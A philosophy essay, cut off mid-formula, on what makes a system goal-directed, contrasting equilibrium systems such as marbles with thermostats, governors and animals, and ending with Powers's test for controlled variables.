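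Perry's candle flame regained its shape only after the gust had stopped, which suggests testing whether a system recovers while the disturbance continues. In a steady wind that adds an acceleration of 100, the marble doesn't fully recover. It comes to rest 2 cm from the bottom, where −50 × 2 + 100 = 0. The room with the adjustable heater doesn't fully recover either. If the outdoor temperature falls from 10 °C to 5 °C and stays there, the room settles at 19 °C, because the heater gives extra heat only while there is an error. A simple Watt governor likewise lets an engine run a little slower under a heavier load. The test therefore can't separate the governor from the marble, since both fail if it requires full recovery and both pass if partial recovery is enough.

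Ashby described an experiment on the governor that can separate goals from equilibria, although he used it to find feedback loops. An experimenter holds the flow of steam constant and changes the engine's speed, and the spread of the governor's arms changes. With the steam still constant, she then moves the arms by hand, and the engine's speed stays the same. The influence runs one way, from speed to arms, from arms to steam, and from steam back to speed.

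Moving the block stretches the spring, and stretching the spring moves the block, so influence runs both ways at the hook between them. The marble has no separate part that registers its position. A thermometer, by contrast, registers a room's temperature while hardly changing it. One could therefore require that a response depend on the state of the system through a one-way link. This condition is stronger than Nagel's independence, which requires only that the parts could be in mismatched states.

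### Accepting that stable systems have goals

Anyone who finds these extra conditions artificial can accept that the marble has a goal. Ashby was willing to describe every stable system as "goal-seeking", and remarked that a medieval scientist would have said that the pendulum seeks the centre. He meant nothing metaphysical by it. On his definition, a system's course is stable within a region if it never leaves that region. A stable system can still be active, like an engine running at constant speed.

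Ashby defined adaptive behaviour in terms of stability. An animal has "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within certain limits for it to survive, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. A kitten that has never met a fire may walk into it or sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away as it flares up, which keeps its skin at a moderate temperature.

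The psychologist William McDougall tried to distinguish living behaviour from mechanical movement by comparing a billiard ball with a guinea-pig. A ball pushed across a table rolls until it runs out of momentum and stays where it stops. A guinea-pig taken from its hole runs back, and tries to get round or over anything in its way. Ashby answered that the guinea-pig was a clear illustration of stability. McDougall had weakened his case by choosing a flat table, because a ball in a bowl also rolls back.

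A detour does not prove intelligence, though the guinea-pig's might seem to set it apart, as Kodaj's barriers in the bowl set a rat apart from a marble. Ashby observed that a stable system can also take an indirect route. One of its variables may move past its final value, stay there while another variable changes, and only then return, because the machine's construction allows no direct path. An onlooker who thought the machine was alive might call this clever. But such a detour is built into the machine, and the guinea-pig can make a different kind, which appears only when an experimenter adds an obstacle.

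Nagel named the problem with this answer. If rivers, bubbles and cooling tea all have goals, then learning that something has a goal tells us little. A defender can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the marble has very little of it. But the degree has to be measured carefully. A marble in a steel bowl returns to the bottom at −40 °C, in the dark and in a vacuum, where a guinea-pig would never reach its hole. If we measure the degree by the range of conditions in which a system succeeds, the marble is more goal-directed than the guinea-pig. The guinea-pig ranks higher only if we count just the conditions for which a system has to compensate, and count different kinds of compensation separately.

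Ashby's claim that adaptation is stability is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only stability that keeps an animal's essential variables within their limits, and he chose those variables for their importance to survival. He therefore did not call a pendulum adaptive. His account distinguishes the cat from the pendulum by what matters to the cat's survival, not by the form of their behaviour.

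### Energy and amplification

The marble and the block are also alike in that the push supplies the energy for their return. Lifting the marble up the side of the bowl stores energy, which the marble releases as it rolls back down. When cold weather cools a room with a thermostat, the heat that warms it again comes from a heater, not from the cold. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's original rule that only active objects have purposes would separate the thermostat from the marble and the block, although Rosenblueth and Wiener later gave it up.

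An energy supply is not enough to make a system goal-directed. A thin layer of water heated from below can organise itself into convection cells, a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) discusses these cells together with whirlpools. Energy flows constantly through both, and their patterns are stable, but neither seems to pursue a goal.

An independent energy supply may not be necessary either. Some greenhouses have a vent with a cylinder of wax that expands in the heat and pushes the vent open. The excess warmth powers the correction, as a push powers a marble's return. But the cylinder needs only a little of that warmth to let much more escape. A governor's arms likewise control far more power than it takes to move them.

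Requiring this kind of amplification, in which a small change controls a larger flow of energy, is better than requiring a system to have its own fuel. It also explains how one thing can affect another without being noticeably affected in return through the same link. The wax can respond to the air without noticeably cooling it, and then affect the air through the vent.

Amplification without correction isn't enough for a goal, as when a shout starts an avalanche. The harder cases combine amplification and correction without a designer or an organism. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, acted as natural nuclear reactors. Groundwater slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going. When the reaction heated the rock enough to drive off the water, it died down, and it started again after the rock cooled and the water returned. A small amount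 of water controlled a large release of energy and kept the heat within limits.

A defender of the amplification requirement has to say that the reactor was directed, in a modest way, towards a limited rate of heating. Anyone who thinks only living things and their tools have goals will find that too generous, but it is a much smaller concession than saying that every pendulum has a goal.

### An outcome that is good for something

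Bedau holds that a system lacks a goal if its return to equilibrium has no value for anything. He would therefore deny that the reactor had a goal, because its regulation benefited nothing. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor's control of an engine is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone.

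Bedau supports this by adding value to the marble example. In one version, a creature keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on various surfaces to find out how steady the surfaces are. The marble moves as it did before, but now it is at least part of a system with a goal. Bedau denies that the larger system's complexity explains the change. A solar system with many planets, rings and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

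"Good for" here means more than "helps to continue". Water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, even though it takes no interest in anything. A constant flow of water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. Bedau accepts that explaining this difference would require a theory of value.

Bedau also rejects a simpler version of his answer, in which an equilibrium counts as a goal if people take an interest in it. On that view, goals would depend on the existence of humans, undiscovered organisms would have none, and someone who cared where a marble came to rest could give the marble a goal. An appeal to benefit avoids all three results, because water can help a plant that no one has ever seen.

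Bedau's example of the marble organ is less persuasive than it first appears. The marble has a function in the creature, as antlers do, but the goal belongs to the creature. Bedau compares the creature with a solar system to show that complexity isn't what matters, but the creature, unlike the solar system, also adjusts its posture to stay upright. A follower of Nagel or Boorse can say that this adjustment gives the organ its function.

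Benefit can also occur without a goal. A pond drains through its outlet after heavy rain until the water is level with the lip again, and a stream refills it after a drought. The steady level is good for the fish, but the pond doesn't seem to aim at it. Bedau can accept this because he treats value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. But he still needs something to distinguish the pond from the creature, and the obvious candidates are the conditions on organisation that he had hoped to replace.

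Value may not be necessary either. A greylag goose will roll a wooden egg back into its nest, steering it from side to side as it wobbles. Retrieving a piece of wood benefits no one, yet the goose is plainly trying to do it. Bedau allows for similar human cases by adding that a person may merely have believed or intended that the outcome would be valuable, but the goose presumably believes nothing about value. One could answer that retrieving *eggs* is good for geese, and that this goose has made a mistake.

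### Activity that can be mistaken

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that goal-directed activities have in common that they can go right or wrong. An action can be reliable or unreliable, accurate or inaccurate, well or badly timed, and effective or ineffective. These standards don't require consciousness or intention, and they apply to parts of an organism as well as to the whole.

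Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a wound exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something that indicates a condition requiring action but is not itself that condition. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they can form a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery.

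Markers also determine when an action stops. Food takes hours to reach the tissues as nutrients, so an animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. A stretched stomach is one of the markers that end the meal earlier. A goose that rolls a wooden egg is also following a marker if it responds to a shape that normally indicates an egg.

The distinction helps with an objection that Matthen and Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infection, so Nagel's account seems to imply that the system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The attack is misdirected because markers on the body's cells are indistinguishable from markers of infection.

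This seems to exclude the marble, although Hill and colleagues don't discuss that case. A marble that gets stuck halfway down has not made a mistake. But a compass needle is harder to exclude. It normally points north, but it points at a magnet placed beside it. The local magnetic field is a reliable but fallible sign of north, just as the amino-acid sequence is a reliable but fallible sign of injury. We call the platelets mistaken and not the needle because we already take stopping blood loss to be a goal of the body, and we don't think the needle has the goal of pointing north.

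Hill and colleagues begin from the premise that organisms have survival goals, such as finding food and fighting infection. They can then explain how an activity can be directed to a goal it doesn't reach. But we can't use the possibility of mistakes to determine which equilibrium systems have goals without that premise.

The ability to learn from mistakes might distinguish goal-directed systems from those that merely return to equilibrium. The worm *C. elegans* at first approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but it learns to avoid the smell after exposure to them. A compass needle never learns to ignore a magnet. But platelets don't learn either, so requiring learning would exclude the case the proposal was built around.

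### An organism's own maintenance

One way to justify the premise about survival goals is Mossio and Bich's 2017 argument that a living system's basic goal is to keep itself in existence. Such a system exists because of what it does, since its parts depend on one another for their production and repair. An enzyme, for example, makes a reaction possible without being used up in it, and the products of such reactions help to build other enzymes and, indirectly, more of the first.

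Bich calls convergence on a final state mere "directionality", because the state is an effect of the process and plays no causal role in it. On this view, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is not goal-directed, because coming to rest there does nothing to produce or repair the marble or the bowl.

Bich's 2024 revision responds to the 2017 account's failure to clearly exclude things like convection cells and whirlpools. On some interpretations, the pattern of a convection cell or a whirlpool constrains the water that forms it, and so helps to keep itself going. The 2017 account also treated maintenance as all or nothing, as though an organism kept producing its parts until it died. But cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy for their reactions, when they are short of it, and they make particular proteins only at certain times.

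He therefore adds regulatory control. Some parts of an organism must respond to conditions inside or outside it by changing the activity of other parts in ways that help maintain the whole. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other enzymes on or off in response to a signal. A convection cell has at most one constraint and nothing that could regulate it, so it has no goal. The revision also allows for mistakes, since a system that selects among several courses of action can select the wrong one and sometimes correct the error.

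Of the available accounts, this one excludes equilibrium systems most thoroughly. Bich follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected in 1953 that cybernetics had confused serving a purpose with having one. A thermostat serves the purposes of the people who installed it, but it has no purpose of its own because it doesn't produce or repair itself. The account therefore excludes the torpedoes, governors and thermostats that the cyberneticians had wanted to classify with animals as goal-directed. Like Boorse's appeal to life, it also fits reproduction awkwardly.

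In regulatory control, a part that senses a shortage and changes another part's activity until the shortage is over is plastic and persistent in Nagel's sense. Bich therefore mostly adds self-production to the robustness criterion rather than replacing it, and the addition determines which system the goal belongs to.

### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is over which differences between a marble and a guinea-pig matter. Further experiments on marbles would not settle it, because everyone agrees about what marbles do. Like Nagel, Bedau tests each condition against judgements that he expects his readers to share. Okasha notes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they could already tell which phenomena were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and treated those judgements as data. If the judgements partly reflect a human habit of seeing purposes, a condition that fits them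 perfectly may describe only that habit.

If the aim is to describe the ordinary concept, it would help to know how people classify cases that differ in one respect at a time. The Oklo reactor has amplification and correction but no beneficiary, the pond has a beneficiary but no amplification, and the goose meets every condition except that its behavior brings no benefit on this occasion. Agreement about these cases would count for or against particular conditions, whereas everyone's agreement about the marble is compatible with nearly all of them.

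If the concept is meant for use in science, each of its conditions must support explanations and predictions. Requiring control through one-way, amplifying links meets this test. A marble returns with only the energy that the push gave it, so its swings can't grow, whereas a controlled system can draw on further energy, so its corrections can increase the deviation. Ashby pointed out that if someone assembles a thermostat with one component reversed, the smallest disturbance grows as it passes round the loop, and nothing in the control limits how hot the system may become. Purpose tremor in patients is a related failure. Someone who knows only that a system returns to equilibrium can't predict whether it can fail in this way.

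On that basis, the robustness criterion can exclude the marble, the pendulum and the block on a spring if it specifies how the compensation must come about. Reaching the same state from different conditions, which was enough for Braithwaite, would no longer be enough. The reactor at Oklo would also count as having a goal, and the criterion couldn't be used to judge whether any goal is worth reaching. Someone who needs a concept of goals for medicine or ethics has good reason to add Bedau's benefit or Bich's self-maintenance, because it matters there whether something can be better or worse off, but an engineer who wants to know why a governor has started to oscillate doesn't need either.

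## Which counterfactuals count, and which goal do they pick out?

A Watt governor controls an engine through one-way, amplifying links, but this shows only that the engine has some goal. To identify the goal, we need to know what the system would have done in other conditions. We also have to decide which conditions matter, and even then the system's behavior in them may fit more than one goal.

### Who sets the range?

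Every system fails in some conditions, and almost every system succeeds in others. A salmon can't get past a high dam, and the heated room can't stay at 20 °C when it is −5 °C outdoors. But even a heater stuck at 1,000 watts keeps the room at 20 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors, so someone who counted only such days could say that it never fails.

Tugby remarks in *Teleology* that it would be somewhat arbitrary to require a system to cope with a specific number of changes. The usual answer is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but we still need a way to measure them. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions suggests one. They hold that a vase is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where it is struck. Suppose we measure the thermostat's success the same way, giving every outdoor temperature equal weight. It keeps the room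 at 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is between 0 and 20 °C. That is 80 per cent of the range from −5 to 20 °C, but only 40 per cent of the range from −30 to 20 °C.

Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, rejects accounts of dispositions that count only "normal" conditions, which is one way we could try to avoid choosing a range. If "normal" means "common", such an account gives the wrong results, because things often stop a disposition from showing itself, as when street noise keeps a tired person awake (an example he quotes from the philosopher Michael Fara). If "normal" means "favourable to this disposition", the account becomes trivial, and for salmon it would mean only that they get home in conditions in which they get home.

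It is better to accept that claims about goals are relative to a range of conditions and deny that this makes them arbitrary. Whether a bridge is strong enough depends on the load, but once we have named a load, we can be wrong about whether the bridge will hold it. Similarly, "the system keeps the room at 20 °C whenever it is between 0 and 20 °C outdoors" is true or false regardless of who says it. The range must include conditions that call for different responses, which excludes the stuck heater, and we must not choose it by finding out where the system succeeds. An ecologist might choose the floods, waterfalls and predators that salmon meet in a particular river. Someone else could choose the conditions that the salmon's ancestors met, but that would make the goal depend on history, which the criterion otherwise leaves out.

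### Dried-up streams and empty mouse holes

Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon is still heading there, but it can't be receiving signals from the stream. He thinks such cases defeat any attempt to define goals by feedback alone.

Scheffler's cat at the empty mouse hole poses a similar problem for Braithwaite, though Scheffler allowed that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that behaviour reach its goal. In Tugby's account of the resulting reply, the cat is after a mouse because it would have caught one if one had appeared. Likewise, the salmon would have arrived if its stream had still been flowing. Both counterfactuals change the surroundings and leave the animal as it is. The salmon also shows its goal along the way, because it compensates for currents and rapids until the water runs out.

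The reply is less convincing when the imagined change has to be enormous. Kroll adapts an example from the linguist Fred Landman about Mary, a delusional and very poor swimmer who thinks she must swim across the Atlantic to save her soul. She enters the water near Boston and drowns after an hour. Kroll says she was trying to swim to the other side, though she wasn't swimming there. She would have succeeded only if the ocean were far narrower or she were a far stronger swimmer. If changes that large count, a marble on a flat floor counts as heading for the bottom of a bowl, since it would get there if the floor were a bowl.

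Some goals can't be achieved under any conditions. A person who tries to write down the largest prime number can't succeed, because there isn't one. A defender of the criterion might say that the person's real goal is to become convinced that she has found it, which could happen if she made a mistake. But she would presumably refuse a drug that convinced her she had found the number when she hadn't, so becoming convinced isn't her goal.

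The criterion therefore works when the goal object is missing but not when the goal is impossible. Tugby admits that his own theory, which treats goals as powers, may have the same problem. The problem is limited because the clear cases of impossible goals involve people, who can represent things that don't exist. In these cases, an inner representation of the goal explains something that a range of successes can't.

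### Mice, cream and candles

An account that allows for missing goal objects risks counting too many things as goals. Scheffler pointed out that the crouching cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared. If its readiness to catch a mouse makes a mouse the goal of its crouching, its readiness to drink cream should make cream the goal too.

Sommerhoff's definition suggests an answer, because it requires the response to fit the circumstances. If the cat had heard scratching behind another wall, it would have crouched there instead. If someone had been about to put out cream in the kitchen, the cat would still have crouched at the hole until it noticed the cream, and then left. The cat is ready to pursue cream, but it isn't crouching to get cream.

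Comparisons of this kind don't always lead to one answer. In *Teleology*, Tugby imagines that his baby son sometimes cried at night while his parents slept, and asks whether the goal was milk, play or a cuddle. If milk would have ended the crying and a cuddle would not, milk is the better answer. If either would have ended it, the goal may have been comfort. Tugby thinks there should be a determinate fact about the goal in such cases, but that fact may be no more specific than comfort.

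Other outcomes are hard to separate because they normally occur together. When the heated room is at 20 °C, the thermostat's sensor also reads 20 °C. A candle under the sensor can separate the two. If it keeps the air there 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat turns down the heater until the sensor reads 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C. If a damp cloth instead cools the sensor by 3 degrees, the thermostat heats the room to 23 °C.

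| Outdoors | At the sensor | Sensor reading | Rest of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | Nothing | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | Nothing | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | Candle | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| 10 °C | Damp cloth | 20 °C | 23 °C |

The first two rows are consistent with either goal, a sensor reading of 20 °C or a room at 20 °C. In the last two, the system keeps the reading constant by making the room too cold or too warm. If the range of conditions includes candles and damp cloths, the goal is the reading, even if the owner bought the thermostat to control the room's temperature.

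This result is awkward because we can make the same kind of change further inside the system. If a device on the sensor's wire adds 2 degrees to its signal, the thermostat will hold the sensor at 18 °C. The signal reaching the controller is then more robust than the sensor's reading. If we always choose the most robust outcome, every goal seems to move inwards, and a cat's goal becomes a pattern of nerve signals instead of a mouse.

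This move is less attractive when a system uses several sources of information. Suppose the room has three sensors and the controller uses the middle reading. With a candle under one of them, that sensor reads 25 °C, the other two read 20 °C and the room stays at 20 °C. The room's temperature is now more robust than that sensor's reading. Candles under two sensors would still push the room away from 20 °C, so the system keeps the middle reading steady in the widest range of conditions. But a cat uses sight, hearing, smell and touch, and may drop a toy mouse after one bite. To describe its goal as a pattern of signals, we would need a long list of patterns with little in common except that mice produce them. "Catching a mouse" predicts nearly the same behaviour and is much simpler.

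### Benefits and steps on the way

Wright's plankton are like the room with one sensor, because they follow an experimenter's lamp as they would follow daylight, although the likely benefit of following daylight is escape from predators.

To find out whether the plankton's goal is light or safety, an experimenter would have to vary the danger as well as the light. If the plankton would follow their usual light level even towards a shoal of fish, light is the goal and safety is only the usual benefit. But some water fleas stay deeper by day when the water contains chemicals from fish. Their depth depends on danger as well as light, so safety is more plausibly their goal.

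The philosopher Morton Beckner gives another example in a 1967 encyclopedia article also called *Teleology*. A male moth normally finds a female by following her scent, but the same scent can draw him to a surface covered with insecticide. Beckner uses the moth to show that an activity can be purposive even on an occasion when it serves no function. The example also distinguishes two possible goals. The moth reaches the source of the scent in both cases but a female in only one, so the source of the scent is the more robust goal.

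Okasha suspects that choosing one effect in a causal chain as "the" goal is partly a matter of convention. We can often narrow the choice by considering conditions in which one effect would occur without another. A swallow that winters in southern Africa crosses the Sahara about as reliably as it arrives there. But if someone released it south of the desert, it would presumably not fly back just to cross it, so the crossing is only a step. Arriving also usually helps the bird feed through the winter. If it would stop at its usual place even in a year without insects, arriving there is the goal, but if it would keep flying until it found insects, food is a better candidate. We have to fall back on interests, as Boorse did, only when no condition would separate two outcomes.

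### Broken systems

Suppose the wire from the thermostat's sensor breaks and the heater sticks at 1,000 watts. The system no longer compensates for changes in the weather, yet we still say its goal was to keep the room at 20 °C. With other faults, such as the bent dial that illustrated Bedau's objection to Nagel, the system still compensates but holds the wrong temperature.

The system with the broken wire would keep the room at 20 °C if someone repaired it, but this doesn't show that it still has that goal. A repairer could also connect the wire in a way that made the system hold the room at 15 °C. To call only the 20 °C connection a repair, we must already know what the system is for. If what a system would do after a repair were enough to give it a goal, a box of unassembled parts would have one too.

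It is simpler to say that the system had a goal until the wire broke and now has none. It still has a function, and we mean that function when we complain that it isn't doing what it should. This view is easy to accept for a thermostat but harder for animals, which often seem to keep their goals when they can no longer reach them.

Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and so usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. The bird's actual and counterfactual behaviour suggests that its goal is to wound, though by hypothesis it is trying to kill. In one version, Tugby supposes that the prey cast unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. If so, the bird might kill its prey in better light, and we can include such light in the range of conditions we consider.

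If the fault is in the bird itself, we can look at whether it turns back to attack a wounded animal again or leaves as soon as it has drawn blood. The direction of its corrections can show its goal even if none of them succeeds. Similarly, a machine that overshoots its target more widely each time never settles on it, but the target's position still determines which way the machine turns.

But if the bird would behave in every condition just like one whose goal was to wound, the criterion implies that wounding is its goal. Someone who insists that it is trying to kill must be relying on something else, such as a desire or the success of the bird's ancestors.

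### When the test changes the system

Testing for a goal can also remove it. The philosopher C. B. Martin described this problem for dispositions. He imagined a machine, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live before contact, so being live can't simply mean that current would flow into a conductor if one touched the wire.

Tugby gives a similar case for Scheffler's cat. If a mouse appeared, the owner would at once offer the cat salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Tugby adds that it may be freezing outside, so if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay in. Each animal has a goal that it would abandon under the conditions that would let it succeed.

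The philosopher David Lewis tried to solve the problem for dispositions by holding fixed the internal property that underlies them. For the cat, we would ask what would have happened if a mouse had appeared and the cat's relevant physical and psychological properties had stayed the same for long enough. We can't say "if it had still wanted the mouse", because a definition of goals that mentions wanting would be circular. We would have to describe the internal state in other terms, which is easy for a thermostat, but no one can yet do it for a cat.

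Lewis's addition doesn't help when something blocks the result without changing the system. An antidote can save someone who has swallowed a poison without making the poison any less deadly. Woodfield suggested adding "if there had been no obstacles" to statements about goals. Tugby answers that we could never list every obstacle. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that prevents success, a statement with this addition means only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it.

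These examples are a stronger objection to a definition that uses one conditional than to one that uses a range of them. The owner with the salmon makes it false that the cat would have caught any mouse that appeared. But it can still be true that the cat would have caught mice in most of a stated range of conditions, since in many of them nobody is offering it salmon.

Kroll's objection to Manley and Wasserman is harder to meet in this way. A computer processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many processes, but it hardly ever would, because anyone able to build one would also fit a fan. Similarly, a guard dog whose owner always chains it up would almost never reach an intruder, so its success rate is close to zero. A defender of the criterion has to include conditions without the chain, however rare. The dog's behavior gives a reason to include them, since it already moves from side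 to side as the intruder does, as far as the chain allows.

A counterfactual can also be true for the wrong reason. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would provoke someone nearby to tear it apart. Similarly, suppose a child puts a marble back in the middle of a flat tray whenever it rolls away. The marble would return after many kinds of disturbance, but only because the child, who has the goal, compensates for them. To avoid counting the marble as goal-directed, we have to ask which parts produce the compensation as well as whether it occurs.

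Kroll responds more radically to the failure of conditional analyses, holding that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end. He argues that a process directed at an end would reach it if the process continued without interruption, and would do so *because* it is directed there. If the same is true of goals, the counterfactuals are only a consequence of having a goal, and the robustness criterion reverses the order of explanation.

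But Kroll's notion of direction is much wider than that of a goal. He applies it to salt dissolving in water and to the expansion of the universe, and he denies that further expansion is a goal or purpose of that process. Kodaj objects to calling such powers teleological, since an electron does not strive to repel other electrons and has no better or worse ways of doing it. Even someone who accepts Kroll's theory has to explain how a salmon differs from dissolving salt. Tugby, who is sympathetic to treating goals as powers, suggests that goal-directed powers are the plastic and persistent ones. On this view, robustness is still the test for which powers are goal-directed.

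### What makes the counterfactuals true?

Something in the actual world must make it true that a system would have behaved differently. For the thermostat, this is the sensor, switch, heater and wiring, together with the laws of nature. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that animals pose a dilemma about whether the counterfactuals determine the goal or the goal determines the counterfactuals. He fears that the dog's goal or intention makes it true that the dog would leave if the door opened. The criterion would then explain goals by facts that depend on goals.

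The thermostat suggests a way out of Tugby's dilemma. Its mechanism makes the counterfactuals true, and to have the goal is just for them to be true. The dog's wish to leave may likewise be a brain state that makes the counterfactuals about the dog true. If so, we can truly say that the dog would leave because it wants to, and a physiologist could in principle describe the same state without mentioning wants. This doesn't prove that such a description exists, but the dilemma doesn't rule one out.

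The answer commits the criterion to some claims about mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues began with a method that ignored an object's internal organisation, but a defender of the criterion must take some account of it to exclude the marble that the child puts back and to say what must stay the same when a test would change the animal. Beckner had already asked whether behavioural criteria make "covert reference" to the nature of the system. He noted that a river gets round obstacles on its way to the sea, but that we don't call its flow purposive. He therefore required that an activity's persistence and sensitivity result from directive correlation.

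This requirement doesn't specify a particular device. A metal strip that bends as it warms, a microchip and a person watching a thermometer could all keep a room at 20 °C over the same range of conditions. The criterion therefore requires a system's parts to work together in a certain way, but it doesn't require them to contain a program or a representation.

### Does behaviour leave the goal open?

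Okasha argues that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, meaning that many goals would fit the behaviour equally well. He grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but he thinks philosophers' experience with similar problems shows that it is better to give up on behaviour and appeal directly to internal factors.

Beckner was more optimistic. He imagined a pilot who sees a rocket follow his aircraft through every evasive turn, and thought the pilot would be right to have no doubt about the rocket's goal. In Beckner's view, we identify goals by successive approximation. Behaviour that looks persistent suggests a goal, and we check this by looking for sensitivity to changed conditions.

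If the aircraft and the rocket had both flown straight, the rocket might merely have been travelling in the same direction. The turns the pilot saw rule that out, but they don't show whether the rocket is following the aircraft or the heat of its engine, since the two turn together. A burning flare would put a heat source away from the aircraft, just as the candle made the sensor reading differ from the temperature of the room. If the rocket turns towards the flare, it is following heat. Okasha is therefore right about the behaviour the pilot has seen so far, but the rocket's behaviour also includes how it would respond to a flare.

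Even if we knew what the rocket would do in every condition, we might still have to choose between descriptions of its goal. "Hit the hottest object ahead" and "keep the bright spot in the centre of the sensor" would predict almost the same flights. Looking inside the rocket may not settle which is right. An engineer would find a circuit that turns the fins until the spot is central, but nothing in the circuit is labelled "heat" or "aircraft". To say what the spot represents, we would need a theory of representation. Some theories explain what an inner state represents by what it responds to in different conditions, and others by its history.

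Okasha's argument is strongest for impossible goals, where there is no successful behaviour to compare, and for damaged animals that would behave just as if they had another goal. It is weaker as a general reason to prefer internal factors, because an inner state can be as ambiguous as the behaviour it produces. How the rocket would behave also limits what we can plausibly say about its inner states. If it would always leave an aircraft for a hotter flare, calling the bright spot a representation of an aircraft would not help the pilot predict where the rocket will go.

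## Testing for a goal by changing the conditions

A flare can show whether a rocket is following an aircraft or the heat of its engine, because it separates two things that normally move together. The control theorist William Powers turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). An experimenter picks a variable that a system may be holding steady, predicts how much a disturbance would change it if nothing compensated, and applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than predicted, the system may be controlling it. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, explains that if the disturbance has its full effect, the experimenter rejects that variable and tries another.

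A candidate goal has to be a variable and a preferred value for it, because the movements that produce the value can differ every time. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, gives examples for a driver about to back out of a driveway. The driver brings the car door to an angle of 80 degrees and later to 0, and reduces the distance between the key and the keyhole to zero. Wind, gravity and friction also act on the door, so the driver has to vary the pull to bring the door to the same angle.

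The result of the test can depend on which variable is proposed as the goal. Nagel thought the knee jerk had no goal, but a 2025 paper on honey bees, also titled *Living Control Systems*, treats the stretch of the thigh muscle as the controlled variable. On this account, the kick is a side effect of resisting the stretch that the doctor's hammer causes.

### One cursor out of four

Powers's subjects watched a short bar of light, the cursor, which they could move up and down a screen with a control stick. A computer added a slow random disturbance:

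cursor position = effect of the stick + disturbance

The subjects could detect the disturbance only through the cursor. When Powers asked them to keep the cursor level with the middle of the screen, it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range, and the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The subjects did equally well when he let them choose another position, so the goal state came from them, not from the apparatus.

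The stick's correlation with the disturbance was usually above 0.99, while its correlation with the cursor was usually below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the cause of the stick's movements would normally discard the cursor because of that low correlation, yet the cursor was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. A well-controlled variable hardly varies, so researchers who only observe tend to overlook it.

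In a harder version, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way. Each subject chose one cursor to hold steady. Since the stick moved all four, nobody could tell which one the subject had chosen by watching the stick alone. Powers identified it with a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

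Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The expected variance is the variance the cursor's position would have if the stick moved as much as it did, but independently of that cursor's disturbance. Sommerhoff's definition relies on a similar comparison between matched and mismatched responses.

Suppose the disturbance and the stick would each, on its own, give a cursor a variance of 100 square millimetres. If their effects are unrelated, the variances add, so the expected variance is 200 square millimetres.

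| What the stick does to the cursor | Observed variance | S |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels most of the disturbance | 4 | 1 − √50 ≈ −6.1 |
| Moves without regard to it | 200 | 1 − √1 = 0 |
| Doubles it | 400 | 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.3 |

Powers typically found values between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. For an uncontrolled cursor, values ranged from −1 to 1 in short runs but were close to 0 over ten minutes, so a slightly negative value from a short run is weak evidence of control.

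Powers then asked his subjects to hold steady some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first. One solution is to keep the first and fourth cursors level while both move. If all four disturbances have a variance of 100, each of these two cursors then scores about −0.7, which could easily occur by chance. The distance between them scores about −9 if its observed variance is 4. An experimenter who tested only single cursors would miss the goal. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of this simple display that a subject could control, and the test can find only those that someone thinks of trying.

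A variable that passes the test must also be one the system senses. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer control it, but covering the other cursors made no difference.

The cardboard check helps with the equilibrium problem. A block on a spring moves less under a steady push than it would without the spring, so it passes the first part of the test. But it has no separate sensor to cover. To stop the spring from responding to the block's position, someone would have to unhook it, which would also stop it from pulling. With a thermostat, one can shield the sensor from the room's air and leave the heater working. The check therefore tests for a one-way link, which the thermostat has and the block lacks. Powers also made this distinction, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had blurred, and complained that Wiener had failed to distinguish a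 compass from a homing missile.

His principle that control systems control what they sense implies that the goal of a thermostat with one sensor is the sensor's reading. The example of the candle under the sensor implied the same.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Powers's test helps to identify an unknown goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, started from a known one and measured how strongly a system is directed towards it. Their measure of persistence is:

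persistence = (G ÷ N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

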